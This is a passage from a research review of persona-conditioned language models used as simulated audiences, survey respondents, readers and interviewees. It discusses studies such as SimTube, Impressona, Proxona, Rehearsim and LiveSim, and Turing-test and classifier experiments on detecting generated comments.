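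With personas, GPT-5.6 Sol's answers varied closely with profession. Almost all the pharmacists (99.5%) put the medication first, and all the molecular specialists put the genetic evidence first. Most research coordinators and clinical investigators wanted a complete eligibility check. Without personas, 58% to 63% of each of the four groups wanted the complete check.

Zhu and colleagues summarise the difference with Cramér's V, which measures how strongly membership of a group goes with the choice of an answer:

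V = √(χ² / (n × (m − 1)))

Here n is the number of responses, and m is the number of groups or options, whichever is smaller. To get χ², one takes each combination of group and option, squares the difference between the actual count and the count expected if the groups did not differ, divides by the expected count, and adds up the results. Suppose 100 students and 100 retired cooks choose between a price list and exact amounts for the soup video. If 60 students and 40 cooks choose the price list, every expected count is 50, χ² is 8, and V is √(8/200), or 0.2. If all the students choose one option and all the cooks choose the other, V is 1.

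In the clinical case, V fell from .928 with personas to .063 without them. This drop was almost inevitable, because without personas the groups were only labels in the records. With 800 responses, four groups and three options, chance alone would give a V of about .06.

The more surprising number is .928, which means that profession almost determined the answer. This is partly because the model was following the personas' instructions about what each profession should look at in a review. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this, and they had no answers from real professionals for comparison.

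In another case, removing the personas reversed the ranking of two designs. Simulated clients of an accounting firm decided whether to accept a letter setting out its terms, either as written or with minor changes. One version revised the limit on the firm's liability, and another revised both that limit and the payment schedule.

| Clients accepting the letter | Liability revised | Liability and payment revised |
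|---|---|---|
| With personas | 11.50% | 28.75% |
| Without personas | 46.25% | 30.75% |

A firm that relied on the clients with personas would revise both terms, while one that relied on the baseline would revise only the liability limit. Almost all of the reversal comes from the letter that revised only the liability limit, which was far less acceptable when the clients had personas. But Zhu and colleagues also assembled the prompts differently in the two conditions, so they can't attribute the reversal to the personas alone.

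The mix of personas also affects the result. The researchers assigned four levels of trust to equal numbers of clients, without estimating how common each level is among real clients. None of the 100 clients at the hostile level accepted the letter with both revisions. With fewer such clients, acceptance would have been higher, and the ranking might have changed again. Personas can therefore affect a decision, but without responses from real clients there is no way to know which ranking was right.

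### Differences that are too large

Real groups overlap a great deal, so clear differences between simulated groups are not necessarily a sign of quality. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared four models' answers with real people's answers to a US survey and an international one. Political views explained about 10% of the variation in real Americans' attitudes to gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. For confidence in banks, they explained 1.5% of the variation in real answers and up to 67% in the models'. Cramér's V, a measure of how strongly two categorical variables are associated, was also typically too high in the models' answers.

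This exaggeration can mislead someone choosing a target audience. The gaps between simulated groups were two to four times too large, and the models identified the wrong group as the most extreme in at least half of the cases. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest.

In the European survey data that Suchecki and Florès used, the persona produced 2.4 to 3.2 times as much variation in the models' answers as in the matched people's. They suggest that the models rely on a few attributes and apply them far more consistently than people do. A simulated student may therefore ask about money every time, when real students would only sometimes ask. However, some differences between personas were too small.

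Personas that share a profile are also too similar to one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two personas with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real respondents with the same profile. Personas may therefore produce one answer per group instead of one answer for the whole audience. The K-pop study could not detect this because it included only one fan of each type.

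Personas can even get the direction of a difference between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons where the real survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the personas in the same paper matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) also found that adding personas to prompts did not consistently bring answers closer to those of the real subgroups.

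### Simulated and real live-stream viewers

Kim and colleagues studied a real YouTube live chat when they designed their prompts, but they did not check whether real fans' message counts vary as much as the simulated ones. Xu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison between simulated and real viewers in *LiveSim*, using the logs of 1,963 live-stream viewers. A model received a profile inferred from a viewer's past behaviour and had to predict whether the viewer's next action in a new session would be to like, comment, send a gift, follow the streamer, send a private message or join a group. After each prediction, the system replaced the model's choice with what the viewer had really done.

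The second column below shows how far the simulated mix of actions was from each viewer's real mix, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Model | Next action correct | Distance from real mix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.0% | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.4% | 0.155 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.0% | 0.034 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 50.7% | 0.053 |
| Doubao-1.8 with updated profiles | 51.9% | 0.030 |

GPT-4o-mini predicted the most actions correctly, but it did so by choosing "comment" about 92% of the time, the same collapse as in the K-pop baseline. A builder who looked only at accuracy would have picked one of the most uniform audiences.

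Xu and colleagues' own method updates each viewer's profile. When a prediction for one of the viewer's earlier sessions is wrong, a model writes a rule about how a particular situation changes that viewer's interest, trust, desire or fatigue. In one example, a viewer with a sceptical profile gradually warmed to an investment stream and finally followed the streamer. The simulated viewer stayed sceptical throughout when given the fixed profile, but with the added rules it went on to like, comment and follow, as the real viewer had.

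The rules mattered most when the system no longer corrected the simulated viewer after each step. Xu and colleagues scored how well the model predicted which viewers would follow, send a private message or join a group, with 100 as a perfect score. On a tenth of the test data, the score fell from 50.3 to 7.1 with fixed profiles, but only from 54.8 to 48.8 with updated ones. The test caused part of the fall, because a simulated viewer could ask a question that the streamer in the recording never answered, and its trust then declined with every step.

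The platform had labelled more than 85% of the sessions as fraud, so the viewers were often under pressure from a scammer. Ordinary audiences may be easier or harder to simulate. Every model in the comparison also had a profile, so the results show that a better profile helps, but not how much a profile adds over none.

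## How writers and creators use persona feedback

People who ask simulated readers for feedback usually have a draft and want to know what to change. Researchers have watched them do this in several small studies and asked what they thought. Most participants found the feedback helpful and revised their work because of it. However, a recurring complaint is that simulated people are too polite or cooperative to expose the problems a real reader would.

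### A text editor with simulated readers

*Writer-Defined AI Personas for On-Demand Feedback Generation* (Benharrak, Zindulka and colleagues, 2024) introduces Impressona, a text editor with simulated readers in a sidebar. The writer fills in a form describing each reader's role, background and preferences for style and content. She then selects a passage and clicks on a reader's name, and GPT-3.5 writes feedback as that reader. The model sees only the persona and the selected passage.

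Sixteen people tried Impressona, five with a first version and eleven with an improved one. Most were students or researchers in their twenties or early thirties, and they worked on texts such as research papers, blog posts and a grant proposal. Many found it hard to describe a reader. Those using the improved version took nearly four minutes on average to write their first persona. Some made the task easier by describing a real person, such as a professor who had taught them.

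The researchers analysed 68 feedback texts and found nearly the same structure in all of them. The simulated reader introduced itself by listing its attributes, praised or summarised the passage, made suggestions and ended with a summary. The researchers counted 63 instances of praise and 66 closing summaries. The suggestions included 47 requests for more examples, 34 for clarification, 26 for more content on the topic and 13 for more detail, but only nine proposals about style, such as using shorter sentences.

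A writer who followed all this advice would mostly have made her text longer. This may be partly because the model considered only part of the text at a time, so it could suggest adding an example that was already in the next paragraph. Two participants wanted feedback that took the whole document into account.

One participant created a "mean" reviewer. Its feedback was less encouraging than usual but still polite, and the model commented on the trait instead of adopting it, writing that "the mean attitude in this context may affect the credibility of the feedback". This defeats the purpose of such a persona, which is to help a writer anticipate a hostile reader's objections.

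All 16 participants called the feedback helpful, and 12 changed their texts. Some revised a passage and then asked the same persona again to check whether the revision had addressed its earlier feedback. This was a weak check because the prompt did not include that feedback, so the second response might have differed by chance, whether or not the passage had improved. One participant felt pressured to make the changes because the persona was supposed to be an expert.

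### Repetition by design

Participants also found the feedback wordy, unspecific and repetitive. "I don't need them to tell me every time who they are," one said. Another wanted only the last third of each response.

The prompt caused some of this. Benharrak and colleagues had included six examples of good feedback, picked from early trials and edited by hand. The examples tied each piece of advice to the persona, with phrases such as "As a history professor, I value that this text", so that writers could see how the attributes they had entered affected the feedback. Models tend to follow the pattern of the examples they receive, so this one introduced the persona every time. The history professor's phrase is also a compliment, so the examples may have encouraged the praise too.

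Such explanations are somewhat useful. If the simulated student says she asks about the price of the soup because she has little money, a cook who isn't making videos for students can ignore the question. By the third comment, however, the cook knows who the student is. The researchers suggest shortening the feedback as users get to know a persona. They tried shorter examples and a firmer request for brevity, but these did not work consistently. Having the model condense its own feedback in a second step looked more promising.

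None of the participants received feedback without a persona, so the study can't show how much of the help came from the personas. Three participants said the feedback resembled ChatGPT's usual answers.

### Personas from a channel's comments

With Proxona, a system that Choi and colleagues built for YouTube creators, users don't have to invent an audience. GPT-4 first summarises each video and what its comments suggest about the viewers. It then uses the summaries to list dimensions, such as expertise, with possible values for each, such as novice or expert. In a test on six channels, it produced an average of five dimensions and 17.5 values per channel.

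The system then takes the 200 longest comments on the channel, plus the three longest from each video not yet included. GPT-4 guesses which values apply to the writer of each comment and leaves a dimension blank if the comment gives no clue. An embedding model turns the comment and its guessed values into a vector x. A method called k-means then sorts the vectors into k groups, trying to minimise a quantity called inertia:

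inertia = Σ |x − μ(x)|²

Here μ(x) is the average of the vectors in the same group as x, and the sum covers all the comments. Inertia is lower when the comments in each group are closer together. Finally, GPT-4 writes a persona for each group, with a name, a job, recent experiences and reasons for watching the channel.

Choi and colleagues used inertia to choose the number of groups, but inertia alone cannot show how many kinds of viewer a channel has, because its lowest achievable value never rises as groups are added. The creator also can't tell from the personas how common each kind of viewer is. Selecting long comments adds another bias, since viewers who write only short ones may have no influence on the personas.

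To test whether the dimensions and groups were useful, six creators compared Proxona's personas for seven channels with baseline personas that GPT-4 wrote directly from the same comments. The creators found Proxona's personas more complete for all seven channels, and also more diverse and less predictable, but the baseline personas seemed more like real viewers to them. These judgements don't show whether the channels actually have viewers like either set of personas.

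The researchers also checked 203 chat responses from the personas for false references to the channel's videos and found them in 10, or 4.9%. A response can pass this check and still express an opinion that none of the channel's viewers hold.

### What the creators did with Proxona

Eleven Korean YouTube creators each planned two videos on topics unrelated to their channels. They planned the first with their usual methods, such as reading channel statistics, and the second with Proxona.

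| Average rating by the creators | Usual methods | Proxona |
|---|---|---|
| Able to explore the audience (out of 7) | 4.73 | 6.09 |
| Discovered new audience preferences (out of 7) | 4.18 | 5.45 |
| Had enough evidence for the plan (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.73 |
| Confident in decisions (out of 7) | 4.55 | 5.82 |
| Completeness of the plan (out of 100) | 73.00 | 86.82 |

All these differences were statistically significant, but Proxona may not have caused them. Every creator used it second, because Choi and colleagues did not want lessons from it to carry over into the other task. The creators also spent the full 30 minutes on the plan with Proxona, compared with an average of under 15 minutes on the other one. The extra practice and time could make any plan feel more complete. The creators also rated their own plans, so the scores don't show whether viewers would have preferred the result.

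One creator, who makes videos about living alone, was surprised by a persona's request to see what she had learned from her daily mistakes. She had been editing such moments out and now planned to keep more of them. An electronics reviewer decided to say more about sustainability after feedback from a persona who cared about the environment. Like the eight creators who tried SimTube, these creators got ideas from the personas that they could judge for themselves.

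Other creators treated the personas as a test audience, although the researchers had told all the creators that the personas were not real audience members. One asked, "Will you watch my Vlog?" Another, who makes tutorials on music production, tried to win the personas over to an idea and dropped it when they still reacted badly. Dropping an idea for this reason is risky because real viewers might have liked it, and the creator will never find out. Two creators exhausted themselves trying to satisfy as many personas as possible.

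A simulated reader's displeasure can affect a writer even when it carries no new information. Zhang, Fu and Lu (2025), in *RevTogether*, gave writers of science stories two contrasting commentators, a "mad scientist" and a "curious girl", each with a cartoon face. The face automatically smiles when the writer accepts a comment and turns angry or disappointed when the writer rejects it, regardless of the comment's quality. All three PhD students who tried the system agreed that the faces had affected their decisions, and one said that an unhappy face had been a motivation to reconsider a comment carefully. The researchers say the study is too small for firm conclusions about effectiveness.

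### Using simulated audiences to choose a message

In an earlier method, simulated audiences chose between finished messages instead of commenting on a draft. *Improving Interpersonal Communication by Simulating Audiences with Language Models* (Liu, Yen and colleagues, 2023) applied it to eight situations, such as an airline's statement after a plane crash. GPT-4 first wrote four pieces of advice for the speaker, one of them deliberately unorthodox. It then wrote 30 candidate messages, each based on one or two pieces of advice. Finally, it listed the audiences that mattered, gave each a weight and compared the messages in pairs from each audience's point of view.

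The researchers used pairs because models often give similar messages the same rating. The method selects the message c with the highest total:

score(c) = Σ compare(c, c′)

The sum runs over all the other messages c′. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. Suppose the cook has three titles for her video. If the simulated audience prefers A to B, prefers B to C and shows no preference between A and C, then A scores 1.5, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5, so she uses A.

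To test the choices, 652 people in the UK rated the messages from 0 to 10 for how well they would achieve the speaker's goal. The last column below shows how often the simulated audience and the human raters preferred the same message in a pair, where 50% is chance.

| Situation | Average of the 30 messages | Message the simulated audience chose | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | 6.03 | 7.95 | 63% |
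| Marriage argument | 6.18 | 7.80 | 65% |
| Product launch | 6.03 | 7.05 | 67% |
| Barista and customer | 4.08 | 5.40 | 64% |
| Sharing secrets | 5.36 | 5.55 | 78% |
| Bargaining | 5.95 | 5.85 | 53% |
| White lie on a date | 6.75 | 6.70 | 43% |
| Dating profile | 5.41 | 5.05 | 41% |

Across the eight situations, the messages the simulated audience chose averaged 6.42, compared with 5.72 for all 30 candidates. Messages that GPT-4 wrote when asked directly averaged 5.60, or 5.88 if it reasoned about the situation first. (Liu and colleagues report 6.44 for the chosen messages, 5.50 for the direct ones and 5.89 for those with reasoning, but those averages count bargaining twice.) The candidates were therefore no better on average than messages from simpler prompts, and most of the improvement came from the audience's choices.

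In the two dating situations, however, a random choice would have been slightly better on average. In bargaining, GPT-4 favored offering to promote the seller on social media in return for a discount, but people rated messages with this offer lower than the rest. The raters were also only imagining themselves in the situation, and someone who has just lost a relative in a plane crash may react differently from an online worker picturing it.

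Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 guess which of two comments on Reddit, a discussion site, had received more upvotes. They used only pairs with a clear winner, 100 from each of five forums. On the cooking forum, GPT-4 was right 59% of the time without a persona and 60% when it played a typical user. When the persona also liked funny comments, accuracy rose to 70.5%. On a strictly moderated social science forum, the same addition reduced accuracy from 79.4% to 61.9%. Describing the audience's tastes affected accuracy far more than simply adding a persona, and describing them wrongly lowered it considerably.

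### Interviewees who answer too well

*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rehearsim, a system on which researchers can practise interviews before they meet real people. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 play the interviewees, using personas based on published research about the group they represent. Twenty-one researchers experienced in interview studies and similar work tried out their questions on it.

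The researchers who tried the simulated interviews often found the answers plausible but unsurprising. The simulated interviewees were unusually articulate and cooperative, and they tended to say everything at once. One researcher said the answers "covered everything", so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions, whereas real people reveal things bit by bit. Nine of the 21 worried that the interviews were too easy or lacked realistic difficulties.

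An interviewee who answers too well can hide a bad question. Suppose the cook asks her viewers whether they could follow the step where she sweats the onions. A real student may not know the term and answer, "I think so." The simulated student's answer draws on the term's meaning and explains how to soften onions over a low heat, so the cook concludes that her instructions were clear. A participant who studies deaf and hard-of-hearing people was similarly concerned that the simulated interviewees' language was too advanced to give much practice in rephrasing questions.

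Telling a model to play a difficult persona does not necessarily make the conversation harder for the user. An interviewee told to be hesitant began every answer with "um". This showed in the text, as did the meanness of Impressona's reviewer, but neither trait made the conversation more difficult. Zhang and colleagues propose interviewees who give brief or vague answers, misunderstand a term or question an assumption. These behaviors give the model something specific to do, as did the conditions that kept some of the simulated K-pop fans quiet.

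Even so, 17 of the 21 researchers revised their plans. One was studying how students order food through an app. A simulated student's answer made her realise that her question assumed people knew what they wanted before they opened the app, so she changed it. Another was studying reactions to misbehaving AI agents and knew the subject well enough to notice that none of the simulated interviewees had mentioned accountability, so she added a question about it.

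The study also shows how unreliable people's own sense of improvement can be. The participants rated eight aspects of their plans before and after using Rehearsim, which gives 168 pairs of ratings. The ratings changed in 119 pairs, but the researchers found a matching revision in only 49 of those. Overall, the ratings and the revisions agreed on whether an aspect had changed in 51.8% of cases, when chance alone would produce about 44%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as a share of the possible improvement over chance:

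κ = (0.518 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.14

A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement. Some participants may have come to see an unchanged question differently, which would be a benefit. But the study had no comparison group, and rereading their plans might have had the same effect. The result is also a reason for caution about the ratings in the Proxona study, where creators judged their own plans.

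### Simulating commenters the model already knows

In *Virtual Comments*, the writer Gwern argues that a chatbot's feedback on an essay tends to be flattering or obvious, so a general request for criticism is hardly worth making. He proposes that the model instead comment on a draft as particular people whose writing it has seen, in this case well-known members of LessWrong, a forum where long essays attract detailed criticism. If even a model can predict a famous critic's objection, the author may as well deal with it before publishing.

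The model would learn from the forum's archive, either through further training or by having the archive in its prompt. It would also predict the score other users would give each comment, and the system would discard comments with low predicted scores to save the author's time. The simulated comments would disappear when the author published the essay.

Gwern points out a serious flaw in asking a model for comments that would score highly. High-scoring comments on LessWrong often contain strong evidence, such as personal experience, so the model is more likely to invent an experience, for example by claiming that it has tried something a hundred times and it never worked. Discarding comments with low predicted scores might not solve this, because a comment with an invented experience can also have a high predicted score.

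The proposal is untested, and Gwern suspects that a simulated version of him would be less harsh than he is. It also depends on a large body of writing by the person being simulated, which the cook's viewers don't have. Naming a colleague whose writing was not in the model's training data would add nothing to a description of that colleague.

### What users are in a position to judge

The people in these studies could judge whether a suggestion improved their work, because they knew the work and what they wanted from it. Their interviews are good evidence that persona feedback can prompt someone to reconsider a draft, but they provide little evidence about whether the persona represents the audience accurately.

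One Impressona user, whose personas were based on an HR manager and his own mother, believed the real person would have answered in much the same way. He may have been right, but like the travel vlogger who tried SimTube, he was relying only on his own idea of the person. He would have had to show the real person the draft to find out.

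## When generated comments pass as human

Raters found SimTube's comments more believable than real ones, but they never had to decide whether a person or a model had written each comment. When researchers ask people to decide, generated comments often pass as human. Classifiers trained on both kinds of comment detect generated ones much more reliably than people do, and giving the model a persona makes little difference to their accuracy.

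### How often readers are fooled

In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated. They took 14 posts from December 2023, on subjects such as food, health and relationships, and had GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B rewrite the comments below each one. Every new comment replied to the same user as the original and had about the same number of words. Usernames and profile pictures were also the same, so the two versions differed only in their text. The prompt told the models to behave like Reddit users but gave them no personas.

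The 203 participants knew that one discussion in each pair was generated and had to pick the human one. They were right in 61% of 1,205 choices. Llama's discussions were harder to spot than GPT-4o's, with 56% of choices correct, compared with 66%.

Bouleimen and colleagues point out that 39% exceeds the 30% error rate often associated with passing the Turing test. But Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who are you?* that the 30% figure comes from Turing's prediction for machines around the year 2000 and was not his criterion for success. People guessing at random would pick the wrong discussion half the time. These participants did slightly better, so the discussions were hard to tell apart but not indistinguishable.

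Reading more comments did not reliably help. Success rose as the discussions grew to eight comments, then fell back towards chance at 16, perhaps because people stopped reading carefully. Only the result for eight comments differed significantly from the result for one.

The most successful participants mainly noticed style. They described the generated comments as too formal or polished and said they lacked the jokes, sarcasm and typos of real ones. Some noticed that the simulated users agreed with one another too much. Others complained that the generated comments were longer, although the lengths matched. The researchers suspect that the generated comments convey less in the same number of words.

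An earlier study, *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments* (Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues, 2024), did use personas. It showed 1,095 people political discussions between humans and bots. The bots had ten different personas and ran on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, all now far out of date. Participants identified the writers correctly only 42% of the time. However, the humans had also been given personas to play, which may have made them harder to recognise, and the study had no bots without personas for comparison.

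Live chats provide better evidence that a persona can fool people. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat with a human and a model at the same time and decide which was human. One prompt gave GPT-4.5 the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games and internet culture and doesn't try very hard to convince anyone. According to the counts in *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026), judges took the model for the human in 73% of 254 games with this prompt and 35% of 141 games without a persona.

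The prompts differed in more than the persona. The other prompt gave GPT-4.5 the goal of convincing the interrogator, and a model trying to seem human may be easier to catch than one that acts indifferent. Even so, this persona gave the model a manner that people don't expect from a chatbot, and a list of age, job and hobbies might not do that.

### Adding information step by step

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to judge whether text was human or generated. They tested nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Eight were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and one had 70 billion.

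The models took the role of particular users and wrote 20 one-sentence replies to real posts as each user. The researchers simulated 250 users of X and 492 members of a Reddit forum on politics. For Bluesky, they used 59 groups of similar accounts instead of individuals.

For each model, they then trained BERT, an older language model that works well as a classifier, on equal numbers of human and generated replies. They tested it on replies that were not in its training data, where an accuracy of 50% would be no better than chance.

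The researchers gave the models more information in steps, keeping what they had already added.

| Added to the prompt or model | Change in classifier accuracy |
|---|---|
| A persona description | Little change, or slightly higher |
| Ten of the user's own replies | About 2 to 6% lower |
| Relevant earlier posts by the user | About 2 to 10% lower |
| Fine-tuning on real replies | Lower for some models, higher for others |

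GPT-4o wrote each persona from the user's real replies, covering their interests, usual topics and style of communication. A creator who invents a viewer has much less to go on. Even with these personas, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. With the best combination of steps, its accuracy typically fell by about 10%, but it remained far above chance.

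Both steps that consistently helped gave the model more of the user's own writing. The second, which Pagan and colleagues call context retrieval, searches the user's earlier posts for ones related to the new message. These posts show what the user has said about the subject and give the model more examples of how the user writes.

### Why samples of writing help more than descriptions

Suppose one of the cook's viewers comments, "ok but WHY so much salt". A description of him might say that he is blunt and informal. Given that description, the model may write, "Honestly, this recipe uses far too much salt." The comment is blunt, but it's a complete sentence with correct punctuation. If the prompt includes the viewer's own comment, it shows the model that he writes six words, skips the full stop and uses capitals when he is annoyed, and models tend to follow such patterns.

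A description also leaves out whatever its writer did not notice, and even a short text can contain many traces of a person. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 single Reddit comments and asked who had written them. Without a list of candidates, it named the right username for 31% of the comments. It did best with very active users, whose writing it had probably seen in training. Both the content and the style of the comments helped it identify people.

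In Schwager and colleagues' test on X replies, a description added little once a model had samples. The table gives the distance in meaning between predicted and real replies, so lower values are better.

| What the model received | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.615 | 0.418 |
| A biography | 0.513 | 0.407 |
| The user's earlier replies | 0.428 | 0.399 |
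| Both | 0.420 | 0.397 |

The user's earlier replies improved the predictions much more than the biography did, and adding the biography to them made almost no difference. But much of what the model learned from those replies was what replies on X are generally like. After fine-tuning on other people's replies, the model did slightly better with no information about the user (0.418) than the original model did with up to 29 of the user's replies (0.428). Giving the fine-tuned model information about the user improved its predictions only a little.

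Creators rarely have 29 comments from one viewer, so it would help them if the model could learn from other people's comments instead. Schwager and colleagues suggest that such examples could at least give the model the right format and length. They did not test this, and examples from other people did not keep SimTube's persona comments short.

### What gives generated replies away

BERT's output does not show how it reached a decision, so Pagan and colleagues also trained a classifier on features that people can interpret, such as the number of words or emojis, and measured how much it relied on each one. A score for toxicity, meaning rude or abusive language, was among the most useful features for telling nearly all the models' text from people's on all three platforms. Expressions of positive emotion also differed between people and models. Impressona had a similar problem, since its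 "mean" reviewer stayed polite.

On X, the classifier also relied on hashtags and emojis. With the best prompts these mattered less, and average word length became the most useful feature on every platform. That could happen even if the models' choice of words didn't get worse, because when examples teach a model to use emojis like a real user, the classifier has to rely more on the differences that remain. Toxicity stayed important, so the examples corrected visible habits better than emotional tone.

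The type of model mattered more than its size. A base model has only learned to continue text, including the insults and half-finished sentences that people post online. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow requests and behave as a helpful assistant. Pagan and colleagues tested both versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the base versions were harder to detect. They suggest that the extra training makes the style more regular. A persona such as an irritable viewer also conflicts with training that rewards politeness. The base model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than smaller ones.

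When given a persona, the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest models to detect, but they also differed from people in an especially large number of topics and emotions. A builder who chose a model by detectability alone could therefore end up with a simulated audience that talks about different things than real people do.

### Sounding human and saying the same thing

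Pagan and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each generated reply and the person's real reply. The prompts that made replies harder to detect also made them less similar to the real ones. On Reddit, for example, the median similarity fell from 0.25 to 0.20.

The researchers then had each model, using its best setup, write 20 replies to every post. They used a classifier to select the reply most likely to pass as human, and separately selected the reply closest in meaning to the real one. The table shows the median similarity to the real reply.

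| Reply | Bluesky | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona description only, no selection | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Most human-sounding of 20 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Closest in meaning of 20 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Picking the most human-sounding reply typically reduced BERT's accuracy by another 5 to 10 percentage points, but it stayed above chance. Picking the reply closest in meaning had no consistent effect on detectability.

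Suppose a real student comments on the soup video, "bro how much was all this". One generated comment might be "lol my pot is way too small for this", which sounds like a student but makes a different point. Another might be "Could you share the total cost of the ingredients?", which is the same question but sounds like an assistant. A creator who wants to understand her audience would learn more from the second.

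Pagan and colleagues compared two ways of selecting from 20 candidate replies, one for sounding human and one for matching the person's meaning. The two methods picked the same reply in about 5 to 10% of cases, when chance alone would give 5%, so style and meaning seem to be almost unrelated among the candidates. The paper describes them as competing goals, but if the most human-sounding replies tended to be the furthest from the person's meaning, the methods should have agreed less often than chance.

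The drop in similarity with better prompts is more direct evidence of a conflict, but Schwager and colleagues found that samples of a user's writing brought replies closer in meaning to the real ones. Length may be one reason for the difference. Without samples, their model's replies were more than four times too long, and correcting that may have made them more similar to the real ones. The models in the other test were limited to one sentence from the start.

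Low similarity is also not always a failure. A viewer might write a different comment if she watched the same video a day later, and Pagan and colleagues had no second reply from the same person to measure that variation. A creator cannot select the closest generated reply before she publishes, because she would need the real comment to compare it with.

In *Individual Turing Test*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) simulated one volunteer using ten years of private messages. Fine-tuning a small model on the messages helped it match the volunteer's style in everyday chat, while retrieving relevant old messages helped more with opinions. Combining both methods gave the best results, so improving style doesn't have to make the content worse, or vice versa.

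Seven of the volunteer's friends and five strangers, who had only a basic profile, then ranked the real and simulated answers by how likely they were to come from the volunteer. The friends most often ranked the real answer first, while the strangers often preferred a simulated one. Most creators know their viewers about as well as those strangers knew the volunteer, so they can judge whether a comment sounds human but not whether it sounds like a particular viewer.

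Friends can't always tell generated messages from real ones either. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system from ten years of one researcher's messages and had the researcher's friends and colleagues chat with both the system and the researcher at once. The participants picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, but 20 rounds are too few to tell whether they did better than guessing.

### Newer tests and stronger models

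In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 8B three of a user's earlier exchanges on X and had it predict the next reply. They tested the original model and a version fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, using 1,000 English and 1,000 German cases. A classifier then labeled replies as human, original model or fine-tuned model.

They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision P (how many of the replies the classifier put in a group belong there) and recall R (how many of the group's replies it found):

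F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With the best combination of features, the English scores were 0.80 for the original model's replies, 0.64 for the fine-tuned model's and 0.65 for human ones, where 1 is perfect. The German results were similar. The classifier recognised the original model's replies fairly easily, even though the model had samples of the user's writing, but often confused the fine-tuned model's replies with human ones. The original model also expressed more positive emotion than people and used conjunctions differently, which the researchers link to more complex sentences.

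Fine-tuning gave mixed results in the tests by Pagan and colleagues, but it tended to help instruction-tuned models. Qwen3 8B is instruction-tuned, so the two studies are consistent on this point.

These were mostly small models, and stronger ones might imitate people better. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and three others on product reviews of about 700 words. They chose 100 reviewers with very consistent styles, which should have made the task easier. They gave each model three reviews by the same person and asked it to write a new one about a different type of product.

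The researchers used a program that measures how much two texts differ in style, with a cutoff that separates pairs by the same author from pairs by different authors. Gemini's reviews passed as the reviewer's own in 32.5% of cases, Claude's in 2.5% and Grok's in 1.5%. The other three models' reviews never passed. Gemini's lead came largely from copying. With the simpler prompt, its reviews contained 743 exact matches with sentences in the samples, compared with 58 between different reviews by the same people. Telling Gemini not to copy reduced the number of matches only to 690.

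A separate classifier recognised more than 95% of the human reviews. Its most useful features included common contractions such as "don't" and "I've". Some contractions appear more than once in the list of features, probably because people and models type different apostrophes, straight or curly, a difference hardly any reader would notice.

Stronger models have also become good at detecting generated text. Desai and colleagues asked models whether a person or an AI had written a text, without training them for the task. Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of the fully generated texts and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly identified who wrote the prose only 55% of the time.

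The texts in that test averaged 751 words, however, and a one-line comment offers much less evidence. Detectors can also depend heavily on their training examples. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026), two detectors were nearly perfect on the kind of social media posts they had trained on but did much worse on posts from another source. Pagan and colleagues trained and tested their classifier on replies from the same model and platform, so a detector would probably do worse on replies from an unknown model. None of these tests covers short comments that a current frontier model wrote with a persona.

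### Why readers miss what classifiers find

Many differences between human and generated comments are in how often a trait appears. Suppose 20% of real comments on cooking videos are rude, but only 5% of generated ones are. If real and generated comments are equally common, the probability that a polite comment is generated is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%, which is hardly better than guessing.

A classifier can combine many such clues. If a comment has ten independent features that are each as weak a sign of a model as politeness is here, the probability that a model wrote it rises to about 85%. Real features overlap, so the gain would be smaller. But a classifier can learn how much weight to give each feature from thousands of labelled replies, while participants in the Collective Turing Test saw at most six pairs of discussions.

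Frequency also matters when someone reads a whole simulated audience. In the same example, 30 real comments would all be polite only about 0.1% of the time, compared with 21% for 30 generated ones. Each comment would be believable, but the lack of rudeness would be strong evidence that the audience was simulated. This may be one reason the annotators who judged YouTube comments in sets preferred the human ones.

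A creator can ignore a classifier that recognises her simulated viewers by their apostrophes. But if it recognises them because they are never annoyed, they will not warn her that a three-minute introduction would irritate real viewers.

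## How irrelevant persona details enter a response

Some simulated viewers make remarks that have more to do with their personas than with the video. SimTube generated a clear example in a comment on a review of the Galaxy S24 Ultra, a smartphone with AI features. Hung and colleagues describe the persona behind the comment as someone who enjoys reading the news, loves new technology, looks for easy ways to make money, wishes to play the stock market well and likes to create websites.

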